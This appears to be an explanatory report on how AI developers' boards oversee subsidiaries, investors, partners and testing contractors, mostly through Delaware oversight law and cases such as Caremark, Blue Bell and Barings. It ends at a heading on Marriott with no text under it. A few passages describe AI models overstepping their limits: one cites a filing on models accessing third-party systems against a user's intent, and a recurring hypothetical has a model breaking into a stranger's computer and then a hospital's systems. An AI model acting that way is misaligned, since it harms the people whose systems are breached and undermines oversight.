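# Board oversight of subsidiaries, investments, partners and contractors at AI developers

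## Which outside companies can affect an AI developer's safety, and who answers for them?

AI developers train AI models and release them for others to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. They depend on many other firms. A developer may own subsidiaries, buy start-ups, hold shares in companies it does not run, sell its models through cloud providers, and pay outside firms to test models, label data or host systems. These firms' work can be safety-relevant, meaning it can change the chance or size of serious harm from the developer's models through access, testing, deployment or security. Board oversight of outside companies concerns whether the developer's directors learn of such matters in time and have the means to act on them.

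Each outside firm has its own managers, and usually its own directors, who answer for what it does. At the developer, one executive normally manages the relationship. The developer's board answers only for whether the developer finds out what the firm is doing with the developer's models and responds. How much this requires depends on the standard used to judge it. The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and to respond to those reports. A director may avoid personal liability under this duty even if the company breaks an AI statute or an agreement, and a company that complies with every statute and agreement may still fall well short of good practice.

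### What directors do and what they know

A company's board is the group of directors who are legally responsible for it and who appoint and remove its chief executive. Executives, whom lawyers call "officers", are the senior managers who run the company or part of it and report to the chief executive or the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the board of a start-up funded by venture capital as hiring and firing senior management, approving pay, stock options and budgets, and advising on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. It does not list daily management among the board's duties.

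Most directors of a large company have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Boards therefore assign particular subjects to committees, small groups of directors who examine them for the rest of the board, but committee members are part-time too. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, the two members of its safety and risk committee were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*.

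Directors in this position know mostly what executives tell them. Governance scholars call the gap between what managers know and what they tell the board "information asymmetry". MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better*, an article from the time of the subprime mortgage crisis, cites a study in which more than two-thirds of directors had no independent channel of information. The figure is old and concerns companies in general. Companies don't simply give directors everything because, according to the article, a mass of raw data leaves a board about as unable to judge the company as a selection that suits its managers.

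*Information asymmetry is good for effective boards* (Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan, 2017) argues that outside directors are effective because they know less about the company than its managers do, though it accepts that some governance failures arise when someone deliberately withholds information. The argument has some merit, since a director who needs an explanation may ask a question that insiders stopped asking years ago. But the subject has to come up first, and a director can't question a manager about a contractor's security breach that nobody has mentioned.

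Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition*, studied a different remedy: putting more of the company's own managers on the board so that the chief executive no longer controls what the board hears. Chief executives tended to have lower pay and less influence when insiders made up a larger share of the board, though the benefit shrank as the number of insiders grew. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that having a second informed person on the board makes a difference.

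With outside companies the gap is wider, because the executive also depends on what someone else chooses to report.

### Five kinds of tie

How much a developer can find out, and how much it can change, depends first on its legal tie to the firm in question.

A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning most of its voting shares. Contracts and statutes often use the broader term "controlled affiliate", which covers subsidiaries and any other entity under the same control as the company in question. A parent can replace its subsidiary's directors, and through them its managers, so in practice it can get almost any record, but someone has to ask for it. A subsidiary is also a separate legal entity with its own staff, often in another country, and the parent's safety rules may have no effect there until someone adopts them. For example, a developer's foreign sales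 subsidiary might give a large customer a version of a model with the filters switched off. The subsidiary may not be breaking any of its own rules, and head office may learn what happened only when the misuse becomes public.

An owner can also control a company's decisions on one subject only. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) discusses a US tax ruling about a company owned equally by a university and a commercial firm, which each chose three of its directors. The university alone approved the curriculum, the training materials and the instructors. An AI developer could reserve safety decisions in a jointly owned company in the same way.

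When an acquisition closes, the acquired company becomes a subsidiary or merges into the buyer. Until then, the buyer sees what the seller agrees to disclose, and competition law limits how far it may direct the other company's business. Afterwards, the buyer has full legal control of systems it barely knows. Once engineers connect the two networks, an intruder with access to the acquired company's network could reach the developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. More such deals may be coming. Anthropic told investors it could spend some of the money from its share offering on other businesses and technology, according to AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*.

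A developer with a minority investment owns too little to control the company, so its influence depends on a contract or a board seat. Venture investors, as Fan and Nguyen explain, bargain for preferred shares, which often let them elect a director and veto certain major decisions. These rights protect the investment and need not include access to incident reports or test results. A director whom the developer places on the other company's board owes duties to that company, which may prevent the director from telling the developer what they learn there. Some stakes carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are mainly its strategic business partners. The most likely safety failure is that a developer is too lenient with a company it has invested in. If it owns a fifth of a start-up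 that builds its product on the developer's models, it loses money by cutting off the start-up's access after a misuse.

A partner that deploys the models offers them to its own customers, for example through a cloud platform. The developer has no say in how the partner runs its business. It can demand little beyond the usage data and incident notices specified in the contract, though it can cut off access if the models run on the developer's servers. Anthropic has warned investors that its customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to stop malicious actors, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An applicant whom the developer would refuse could get access through a partner with laxer checks. Anthropic also relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and the major cloud providers sell competing models.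 A developer in that position cannot easily threaten to leave a partner that is slow to hand over its logs.

Contractors are outside firms that a developer pays to do work such as testing models, labelling data or hosting systems. The developer decides what to order and can end the contract, but the contractor's managers decide who does the work and how. A testing firm might, for instance, leave a supposedly sealed test environment open to the internet. The developer has a right only to the information specified in the contract, and that right may not extend to subcontractors, with whom it has no agreement. Another problem is that testers may be hired by the people whose work they examine. In October 2026 OpenAI's research leaders announced that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and that details would follow, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends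 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. One important detail will be whether the assessors are allowed to report directly to the board.

One company can have several of these ties at once. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, held about 27% of its for-profit company after the 2025 restructuring, and shares revenue and collaborates on technology with it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. If the finance chief reports to the board on such an investment and the head of engineering reports on the technical work, there may well be nobody who reports on the relationship as a whole.

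### How news of a problem reaches the board

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic names access to third-party systems among the things its models could do against a user's intent. Suppose an engineer at a contractor that tests a new model for dangerous abilities notices that the model got into someone else's computer during a test. The engineer tells a supervisor, who perhaps talks to a lawyer and then tells the firm's contact at the developer, a mid-level researcher. The contact tells the executive in charge of testing, who decides whether to take it to the board's safety committee. The committee then decides whether the full board needs to know.

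Any of these people can stop the news. The contact may mistake the event for a harmless glitch, or the executive may reduce it to one line in a long set of board papers. The contractor may deliberately hold it back for fear of losing the work. The executive may do the same, expecting to fix the problem before the next meeting and seeing no reason to delay a launch. An executive who owns shares in the contractor also has a personal reason to keep quiet.

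Suppose, for illustration, that a serious problem at an outside firm reaches the board through four handoffs (firm to contact, contact to executive, executive to committee, committee to board), and that each independently succeeds 90% of the time. The board then hears of about 66% (0.9⁴) of serious problems. Adding contacts at the outside firm could raise this to at most 81% (0.9²), because problems that reach the executive must still pass through the last two handoffs. Adding a second, equally reliable route that shares no people with the first would raise it to about 88%. If the executive deliberately withholds a problem, the second route still has about a 66% chance of bringing it to the board.

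Companies put parts of this chain in writing. *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, a secondary source of limited authority from Conservative Free Press, describes the process under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give risk reports final approval. The approved reports then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint a majority of its directors. The board and trustees also receive the reviewers' underlying feedback, which is important because it lets directors compare what the reviewers wrote with what the two executives approved.

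Staff sometimes bypass their managers and appeal to the board directly. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to its directors and its safety committee, among others, warning that their dismissal could discourage people from speaking openly. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, Financial Express reported. Whichever account is right, an open letter after a dismissal is a poor substitute for a regular channel to the board. A contractor's employees are in a worse position, because they may not even know who the developer's directors are.

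### A personal stake and a single source

A board's reliance on an executive can be a problem for two reasons. The executive may have a personal stake in the outside company, such as shares, a paid position or a relative who runs it. The executive may also be the board's only source of information about that company, which is a problem even if the executive has no stake in it.

A personal stake in an outside firm affects an executive's judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, in which someone without a stake takes over the executive's decisions about the firm. This requires the board to know about the stake, so the executive has to disclose it first. Recusal doesn't solve the separate problem of the board relying on one executive for its information. Even an honest executive may be overworked or too optimistic, or may have believed what the outside firm said. The board therefore needs another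 source of information, such as internal audit (staff who check the developer's own controls and report to the board rather than to the managers they check) or a right to question the outside firm directly.

The two problems can occur together when an executive has a personal stake in a contractor and also holds most of the company's knowledge about it. Recusing that executive removes the personal stake from the decision, but leaves the board with less information unless it first finds someone else who understands the relationship.

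### OpenAI: a board above a subsidiary

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In the structure Aprill and colleagues describe, the nonprofit's board controlled the business through an intermediate company, which was the general partner of one entity and the manager of another. Microsoft owned 49% of the lower of these two entities. OpenAI replaced that structure on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated public purpose.

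When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls the Group because special voting rights let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, says in its *November update* that only the Foundation can appoint the directors, but that its right to remove them is not exclusive.

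The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across OpenAI, belongs to the Foundation's board. That board and the Group's board have nearly the same members. In mid-2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. All except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the Group's board, and a second director was to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced in September 2026 that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

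OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards is meant to avoid fragmented governance. It means the Foundation doesn't have to wait for a separate set of directors to report to it, but it doesn't give the Foundation a second source of information. On either board, the directors learn about the business and the outside firms it deals with largely from the Group's executives. Kolter attends the Group's board meetings as an observer, so he can hear the same briefings but cannot vote.

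## How far does company law let directors rely on an executive?

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties, and it lets directors rely heavily on executives. A director who honestly believes an executive's false report will almost never have to pay for the harm that follows. Directors are more likely to be held liable if they never asked for reports on a central danger, or if they knew of a serious problem and did nothing.

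### What the statute allows

Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed by its board or "under the direction of" the board. The second phrase lets directors leave the running of the company to executives and supervise them. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to the decisions of directors who have acted loyally and carefully, even if those decisions turn out badly.

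A board may also delegate work to a committee of one or more directors. The committee may exercise nearly all the board's powers, but it can't change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. A board could therefore authorise its safety committee to stop a launch or end a contractor's access to a model. Only directors can be members, so a panel of executives and outside advisers is not a board committee.

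Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on other people. A director is "fully protected" under these conditions:

1. The director relies in good faith, while carrying out a director's duties.
2. The director relies on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements that someone has presented to the company.
3. That person is an officer or employee of the company, a committee of its board, or an outsider.
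4. If the person is an outsider, the director reasonably believes that the subject is within the outsider's professional or expert competence.
5. The company, or someone acting for it, selected the outsider with reasonable care.

Uebler (2010) explains that directors often have no choice but to rely on lawyers, economists and investment bankers, particularly when valuing a company. Similarly, few directors could test an AI model themselves.

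The last two conditions apply only to outsiders. A director may rely on a vice-president's report without checking how the company chose the vice-president, but a testing contractor's report protects the director only if the company chose the contractor with care. A subsidiary's managers probably count as outsiders too, since they work for a different company. Public companies increasingly use AI systems for compliance monitoring and cybersecurity surveillance, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statute doesn't mention reports produced by AI systems, so a director would probably have to treat them as company records or rely on the executive who presents them.

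A director can rely on an executive's report only after receiving one. If none has come, the duty of oversight determines whether the director is at fault.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law. It held that directors had no duty to operate a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. Many people took this to mean that a board could wait until someone reported a problem.

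Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, rejected that reading. Caremark was a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. In August 1994 prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to send it patients. The next day shareholders brought a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, against its directors. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Allen, the senior judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, had only to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he also set out what directors owe. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. The board decides how detailed the system should be.

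Allen considered the claims against Caremark's own directors extremely weak. The board had a committee for compliance, an internal audit plan and an outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, which had reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls the year before the indictment. Experts had told the board that the payments were lawful, though open to challenge. Allen accepted that any system will sometimes fail and that even senior executives and directors may be misled.

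Under the standard the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can breach their duty of oversight in two ways. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. An example of the second is ignoring a red flag, meaning a warning that reaches the board and that directors acting in good faith would not ignore.

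Both kinds of breach require bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly disregarded their duty. Carelessness isn't enough. Delaware lets a company's charter waive its directors' liability for breaching the duty of care, but not for acting in bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty.

Most claims fail long before trial. Shareholders have to describe particular facts in their complaint before they can question witnesses, so they depend on public information and whatever board minutes they can obtain. Those minutes usually record some kind of oversight system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court (Strine, 2019) said that claims typically fail if the board had a relevant committee, required regular reports, or used outside monitors, auditors or consultants. Even a poor system is generally enough to defeat a claim. The Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against General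 Motors' directors, although customers had died, because the shareholders were really complaining that the company should have had a better system. In *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), it dismissed a claim even though managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee.

Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must also ask the board to sue before suing on its behalf, or show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue.

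Allen defended the high bar by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to become directors. This is partly right, because outside directors have little to gain from the job compared with what they could lose. But the high bar also makes winning an oversight case weak evidence that a board was well informed. Directors may be able to defend themselves just by showing that they sat on a committee that met four times a year, even if it learned very little.

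### Blue Bell's board and the audit that "went well"

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In 2015 the dangerous bacterium listeria spread from the company's plants into its products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut down production and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had years of warning. Inspectors had repeatedly found failures at the plants, such as condensation dripping into open cartons. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. None of this appears in the minutes of board meetings before the recall. Their only item on food safety is from September 2014, when the vice-president of operations told directors that a recent outside audit "went well".

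The directors argued that Blue Bell followed food regulations, gave its staff safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly spoke to the board about operations. Strine was unconvinced. The regulations and manuals guided managers but did not show that the board had its own way to learn about food safety. Managers at any company are likely to mention some operational matter at every board meeting, so if such remarks were enough to satisfy the directors' duty, the duty would be meaningless. Directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and food safety was "mission critical" for a firm that sold little except ice cream. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

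The suit nearly failed because the lower court found only seven directors too close to the chief executive to decide impartially whether to sue him, and the shareholder needed eight. The Supreme Court counted a former finance chief as the eighth. He owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a university building after him.

Blue Bell was a holding company, and a partnership it controlled made the ice cream. The courts treated the group as one business, so Blue Bell's directors could not argue that safety was the partnership's responsibility.

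*Marchand* is a limited precedent. The ruling allowed the shareholder to gather evidence but did not hold any director liable. The facts were also extreme, because the board had apparently made no effort. Even so, lawyers read it as a rule about who decides what the board hears. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that a board must have its own structure for monitoring any mission-critical risk and may not simply rely on what managers choose to report. It notes that a later ruling on Boeing applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety.

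An AI developer's board would struggle to argue that the safety of its models is a side issue. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, adds that piecemeal oversight by operational managers isn't enough, and that directors need a view of AI risk across the whole company. For outside companies, this would mean that even if a good manager oversees each contractor, the board still needs someone to report to it on all of them. Law firms sell advice on oversight systems, so they have a reason to describe the duty broadly, but the argument follows fairly directly from Strine's.

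### The executive's own duty

An executive on whom a board relies also has a duty of oversight. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) concerned shareholders' claims that the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, held that officers owe the same duty as directors, usually limited to their own areas of responsibility. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need, deal with red flags in their area and report them upwards. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it concerns another department. Like directors, officers are liable only if they act in bad faith.

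Laster also said that under section 141(e), a board can rely in good faith on an officer who does this job badly, as long as it has no reason to know about the poor work. So when a vice-president conceals a contractor's breach, usually only the vice-president is legally at fault.

In practice, even that fault may go unpunished. Laster dismissed the rest of the McDonald's suit on March 1, 2023, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald's Directors Dismissed* (2023) reports that the shareholders had not stated a sufficient claim that the directors had breached their duty of oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* records that the claim against Fairhurst failed because the shareholders had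 not first asked McDonald's board to sue him. So if an executive hides something from the board, that same board normally decides whether to sue the executive.

Under the Delaware Code, a company's bylaws or a board resolution sets its officers' titles and duties, so a "vice-president" mentioned in neither may legally be an ordinary employee. Directors can rely on employees too, but it is less certain that an employee owes the duty Laster described.

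### Does the duty cover harm that no law forbids?

Caremark, Blue Bell and McDonald's all faced accusations that someone had broken a law or regulation. An AI model could do great harm without anyone breaking one, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty of oversight covers such harm.

On the narrow view, the duty covers only legal compliance. Shareholders want directors to take business risks, and a court that made directors pay for risks that turned out badly would be replacing their judgement with its own. Allen warned that personal liability would push companies towards safer and less useful investments. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage investments that had cost the bank billions. Compliance is different because directors have no discretion to break the law, so a court that enforces it doesn't second-guess a business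 decision.

The texts of the rulings mostly support a broader view. The reporting system Allen described covered business performance as well as compliance, and Strine described a duty to monitor operational viability and financial performance too. In the second McDonald's ruling, Laster began from the principle that directors can't be loyal while consciously ignoring evidence that the company is suffering harm. The law firm Mayer Brown reads that ruling as rejecting the belief that the duty covers only "mission critical" or central compliance risks. Laster traced that belief to some of the wording in *Marchand*.

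*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, takes a middle position. A risk that no statute covers may still fall under directors' duty of oversight if the company depends heavily on the thing at risk, the danger is widespread, and non-binding standards point to a need to act. The paper cites *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a case about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The court dismissed that claim, so the case is weak support for holding directors liable.

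The broad view probably describes directors' duties more accurately, though the narrow view is probably a better guide to which suits succeed. Bad faith is much easier to show when the conduct was illegal, because a director who knew about it can't defend it as a business risk. Suppose a contractor rushes a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and no statute requires the test. If the board hears that the test was rushed and approves the release anyway, the business judgment rule will probably protect the board, however bad the decision. Shareholders have a much better argument if the board never arranged to hear about dangerous abilities at all.

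The law covers more AI harms than one might expect. If a model enters a stranger's computer during a test, that may violate decades-old computer-crime laws, and AI statutes are turning some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. But directors have few standards to measure their oversight of AI against. Listed companies must have audit committees with charters and independent members, and Akin points out that this gives directors a baseline in accounting that they lack for AI. The courts haven't supplied one either. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

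### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Section 141 and the duty of oversight apply to them as to other Delaware companies, but Delaware also requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Directors who delay a profitable launch for safety therefore have a stronger legal justification than they would at a conventional corporation.

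The rules protect outsiders much less. A person harmed by the company's model can't sue the directors for balancing competing interests badly. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, an informed director with no personal interest in the decision is protected unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. A shareholder could reasonably argue that a charter promising safe AI makes safety mission critical in the *Marchand* sense, but that argument is untested.

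The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit. Delaware nonprofits are usually companies without shares, and Section 141, including its protection for reliance, also covers these companies unless the charter provides otherwise. The main difference is who can enforce the directors' duties. The statute treats a nonprofit's members as its shareholders, but many charities have no members, and then the state's attorney general is the main enforcer. Because the boards of the Foundation and the Group overlap, the same person could have to answer to the attorney general for one role and to shareholders for the other.

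### One vice-president and a testing contractor

Consider again a contractor that tests a developer's models for dangerous abilities. One vice-president, an officer of the company, chose the contractor, manages the contract and is the board's only source of information about the contractor. In March, a model under test breaks into a stranger's computer. The contractor tells the vice-president, who does nothing. In September, after the model's release, it breaks into a hospital's systems and causes serious harm, and shareholders sue the directors. Assume they can show that most of the directors could not impartially decide whether the company should sue. No court has decided such a case, so the results below are predictions.

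If the board has received no reports, the outcome depends on what else it hears about safety. A board with no safety committee, no scheduled discussion of safety and no rule requiring reports is in much the same position as Blue Bell's, and the suit would probably go forward. Section 141(e) wouldn't protect the directors, because they relied on nothing. A board whose committee regularly reviews model safety but has never asked about contractors would probably win, because the shareholders would be complaining that an existing system should have been better, as General Motors' shareholders did. The duty covers the central risk as a whole, and a court is unlikely to require separate reports on every outside firm.

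Clean reports normally protect the directors. Suppose the safety committee requires a quarterly report on testing, and the vice-president falsely writes each time that the contractor found nothing unusual. The directors had a reporting system, relied on it in good faith and had no reason to suspect a lie, so the claim against them should fail, as it did in *Desimone*. The vice-president could be liable for consciously hiding a red flag. The result is less certain if nobody required the reports and the vice-president only mentioned from time to time that testing was going well. Blue Bell's directors had received a favourable remark of that kind, but the claim against them still got past the first stage of the case.

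Suppose in April one of the contractor's engineers writes to the committee's chair about the break-in, and the chair tells the other directors. They can no longer claim they had no reason to doubt the clean reports. Shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew of the problem and consciously failed to act, and that their failure was "sustained, systematic, or striking", in the words of the second McDonald's ruling. Leaving the letter unread for a week wouldn't meet that test. If the directors discussed it and then approved the release without asking any questions, the suit would probably survive. If they asked the vice-president to investigate and accepted a plausible but wrong answer, they would probably be safe. But the letter accuses the vice-president, so asking him or her to investigate is poor practice and might itself suggest that the directors didn't want to know.

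In the last variation, the vice-president owns shares in the contractor and the directors know it. Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers contracts with a firm in which an officer has a financial interest. It protects directors and officers from damages over the conflict if the board or a committee knew the material facts and a majority of its disinterested directors approved the contract in good faith and without gross negligence. They are also protected if disinterested shareholders approved the contract or if it is proved fair to the company.

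That approval settles whether the company could properly sign the contract, but it doesn't make the vice-president's later reports more reliable. Directors who keep relying on those reports alone would probably still escape liability if nothing else seemed wrong, since owning shares gives someone a motive to deceive but isn't evidence of deception. Any sign of trouble would quickly weaken their position, because a court could more easily infer that they chose not to look. The contractor's own written findings might not protect them either. Section 141(e) requires the company to have selected an outside expert with reasonable care, and the person who selected this contractor stood to profit from the choice.

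## What have courts said when trouble began in a subsidiary, an acquired company or a supplier?

Courts have ruled in cases against directors after trouble began in a foreign subsidiary, a newly bought company and a supplier's factory, but none has yet ruled on directors whose AI testing contractor hid a break-in from them. The first case below, about the bank Barings, is an English case that went to a full trial. The others come from Delaware, where the court decided only whether a shareholders' suit could continue. As with Blue Bell, a refusal to dismiss doesn't mean the court found the directors liable. At that stage the judge takes the complaint's specific allegations as true, and such suits often settle before anyone proves them.

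### Barings and its trader in Singapore

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, the general manager of its subsidiary Barings Futures (Singapore), lost more than £800 million in unauthorised derivatives trading. According to Gray, in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Baker & Others*, the holding company and several subsidiaries went into administration, an English insolvency procedure, as soon as the scale of the losses emerged.

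Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses in an account that London didn't examine. The directors in London heard mostly good news. Leeson reported large profits from arbitrage, which means buying and selling the same contracts on two exchanges to gain from small price differences. Arbitrage should carry little risk and earn modest sums, yet London sent him hundreds of millions of pounds to cover the deposits that the exchanges required. Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in 1994 and recommended that someone else run the settlement office, but managers had not made the change by the time the bank failed.

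The British government asked the High Court to disqualify several directors from running companies. Three of them fought the case. Ron Baker, who headed the business that included Leeson's trading, relied on Leeson's account of the trading without understanding how it could earn so much. Andrew Tuckey, the parent's deputy chairman, relied on the executives below him. Anthony Gamby was in charge of settlements. Jonathan Parker, the judge in *In Re Barings Plc* (1998), found all three unfit and banned them for between four and six years. The Court of Appeal later dismissed Baker's appeal.

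Parker set out three propositions that English courts still use. Directors have a continuing duty, collectively and individually, to know and understand the company's business well enough to do their jobs. They may delegate work to people below them and trust those people's competence and integrity to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise the work. How much supervision a director owes depends on the facts, including the director's role in management.

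*Directors' Duties a Case Study* treats the case as mainly about the duties of care, skill and diligence. This makes the English test much stricter than Delaware's. It was enough to prove that Baker had been too incompetent to be trusted with a company, whether or not he knew he was neglecting his duty. The penalty also differs, because the director is banned from running companies rather than ordered to pay damages. Part-time directors are not exempt. Mills & Reeve's *Disqualification of non-executive director* (2022) describes a case against a director whose role was to attract investors and who had left the running of the company to others. The law firm considers it well settled that directors who delegate work must supervise it and assess the results.

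Disqualification cases usually follow an insolvency, so directors of a financially healthy AI developer are unlikely to face one. But Barings shows that good results can be a warning sign, as when a trader makes large profits supposedly without taking any risk. A board has as much reason to question a testing contractor that always finishes early and never finds a dangerous ability.

### Puda Coal and Kandi

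Puda Coal was a Delaware company listed in the United States. Its only substantial asset was a 90% stake in a coal business in Shanxi, China. According to the shareholders' complaint, its chairman, Ming Zhao, transferred the stake to himself in 2009, then sold part of it and pledged the rest for a loan. Puda kept raising money from American investors, who thought it still owned the stake.

The outside directors relied on Zhao and did not learn of the transfer for well over a year. They found out in 2011, after an investor betting against the shares published the Chinese ownership records. Anyone able to search those records could have discovered the transfer.

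Strine, who then headed the Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the suit in February 2013. He said that directors of a company whose assets are in China have to spend time there, set up controls that work there, and hire competent lawyers and accountants. He added that directors who don't know the language need help from someone who does. The outside directors had resigned after discovering the theft, which left the company in the hands of the man they suspected. Strine thought that resigning might itself be a breach of duty. The ruling is unusually direct about what a board must do to oversee distant operations, but he gave it orally from the bench, so it carries less weight than a written opinion.

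*Hughes v. Hu* (2020) concerned Kandi Technologies, another Delaware company with its business in China, where it made parts for electric vehicles. According to *Director Oversight Duty Claims* (McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020), Kandi had repeatedly failed to report accurately on related-party transactions, which are deals with people or companies connected to it or its managers. It publicly admitted serious weaknesses in its accounting, promised to fix them, and eventually had to restate three years of accounts.

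Kandi had an audit committee, a finance chief, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an outside auditor. But according to the documents the company gave the shareholders, the committee typically met once a year and never for more than an hour. It let managers decide on replacing the outside auditor, and it approved related-party transactions by written consent instead of meeting. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim, holding that such "trappings of oversight" did not protect directors who had blindly followed management after it had shown that it couldn't report accurately.

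Having a committee is normally enough to defeat an oversight claim, so *Hughes* is a fairly narrow exception. The directors already knew that the reports were unreliable. A committee that met just as rarely but had no sign of trouble would have a much better defence. The decision about the auditor also matters because an outside auditor is supposed to give directors a second source of information, and the people whom the auditor checked were choosing the replacement.

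### AmerisourceBergen's pharmacy

AmerisourceBergen was a large American distributor of medicines. One of its indirect subsidiaries, a pharmacy, bought single-dose vials of cancer drugs and put the drugs into syringes for doctors. Manufacturers overfill such vials so that staff can lose a little of the drug and still give a full dose. The pharmacy illegally pooled the excess, which it was supposed to throw away, and sold it in extra syringes. The company later paid significant criminal and civil penalties.

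In *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou* (2020), shareholders alleged that the parent's directors had ignored several warnings. In 2007 the audit committee received an independent report that the company had failed to bring the pharmacy and the pharmacy's immediate parent into its compliance and reporting system. Executives and directors of various subsidiaries were overseeing compliance there instead. In a 2010 whistleblower suit, the former chief operating officer of the pharmacy's immediate parent called the syringe business an "overfill laundering scheme". The directors must have known of this suit, because they signed an annual report that mentioned it. Prosecutors also sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, but the board's minutes contained no discussion of it.

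The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. The directors argued that the company had hired law firms to review the allegations, but the court held that this alone didn't show that the board had dealt with them. As McLaughlin and McGovern explain, the shareholders were entitled to the inference that the board had never discussed the subpoena, because the heavily redacted minutes didn't mention it. That inference may have been wrong, since boards sometimes discuss legal trouble without recording it, but a full trial could have corrected it.

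AmerisourceBergen had a far wider business than Blue Bell, but the court still treated the safety of its medicines as mission critical. The board of a larger group that includes an AI developer therefore can't treat a central danger as minor just because a small subsidiary creates it. The 2007 report is probably the closest parallel to an AI developer's position. Suppose a consultant tells a developer's audit committee that a subsidiary has no route for reporting misuse of its models to head office, and the committee leaves the matter with the subsidiary's managers. If the subsidiary's customers later use the models illegally, shareholders can point to the consultant's report. A second warning describing that specific misuse would make their case much stronger.

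### Marriott and the systems it bought with Starwood

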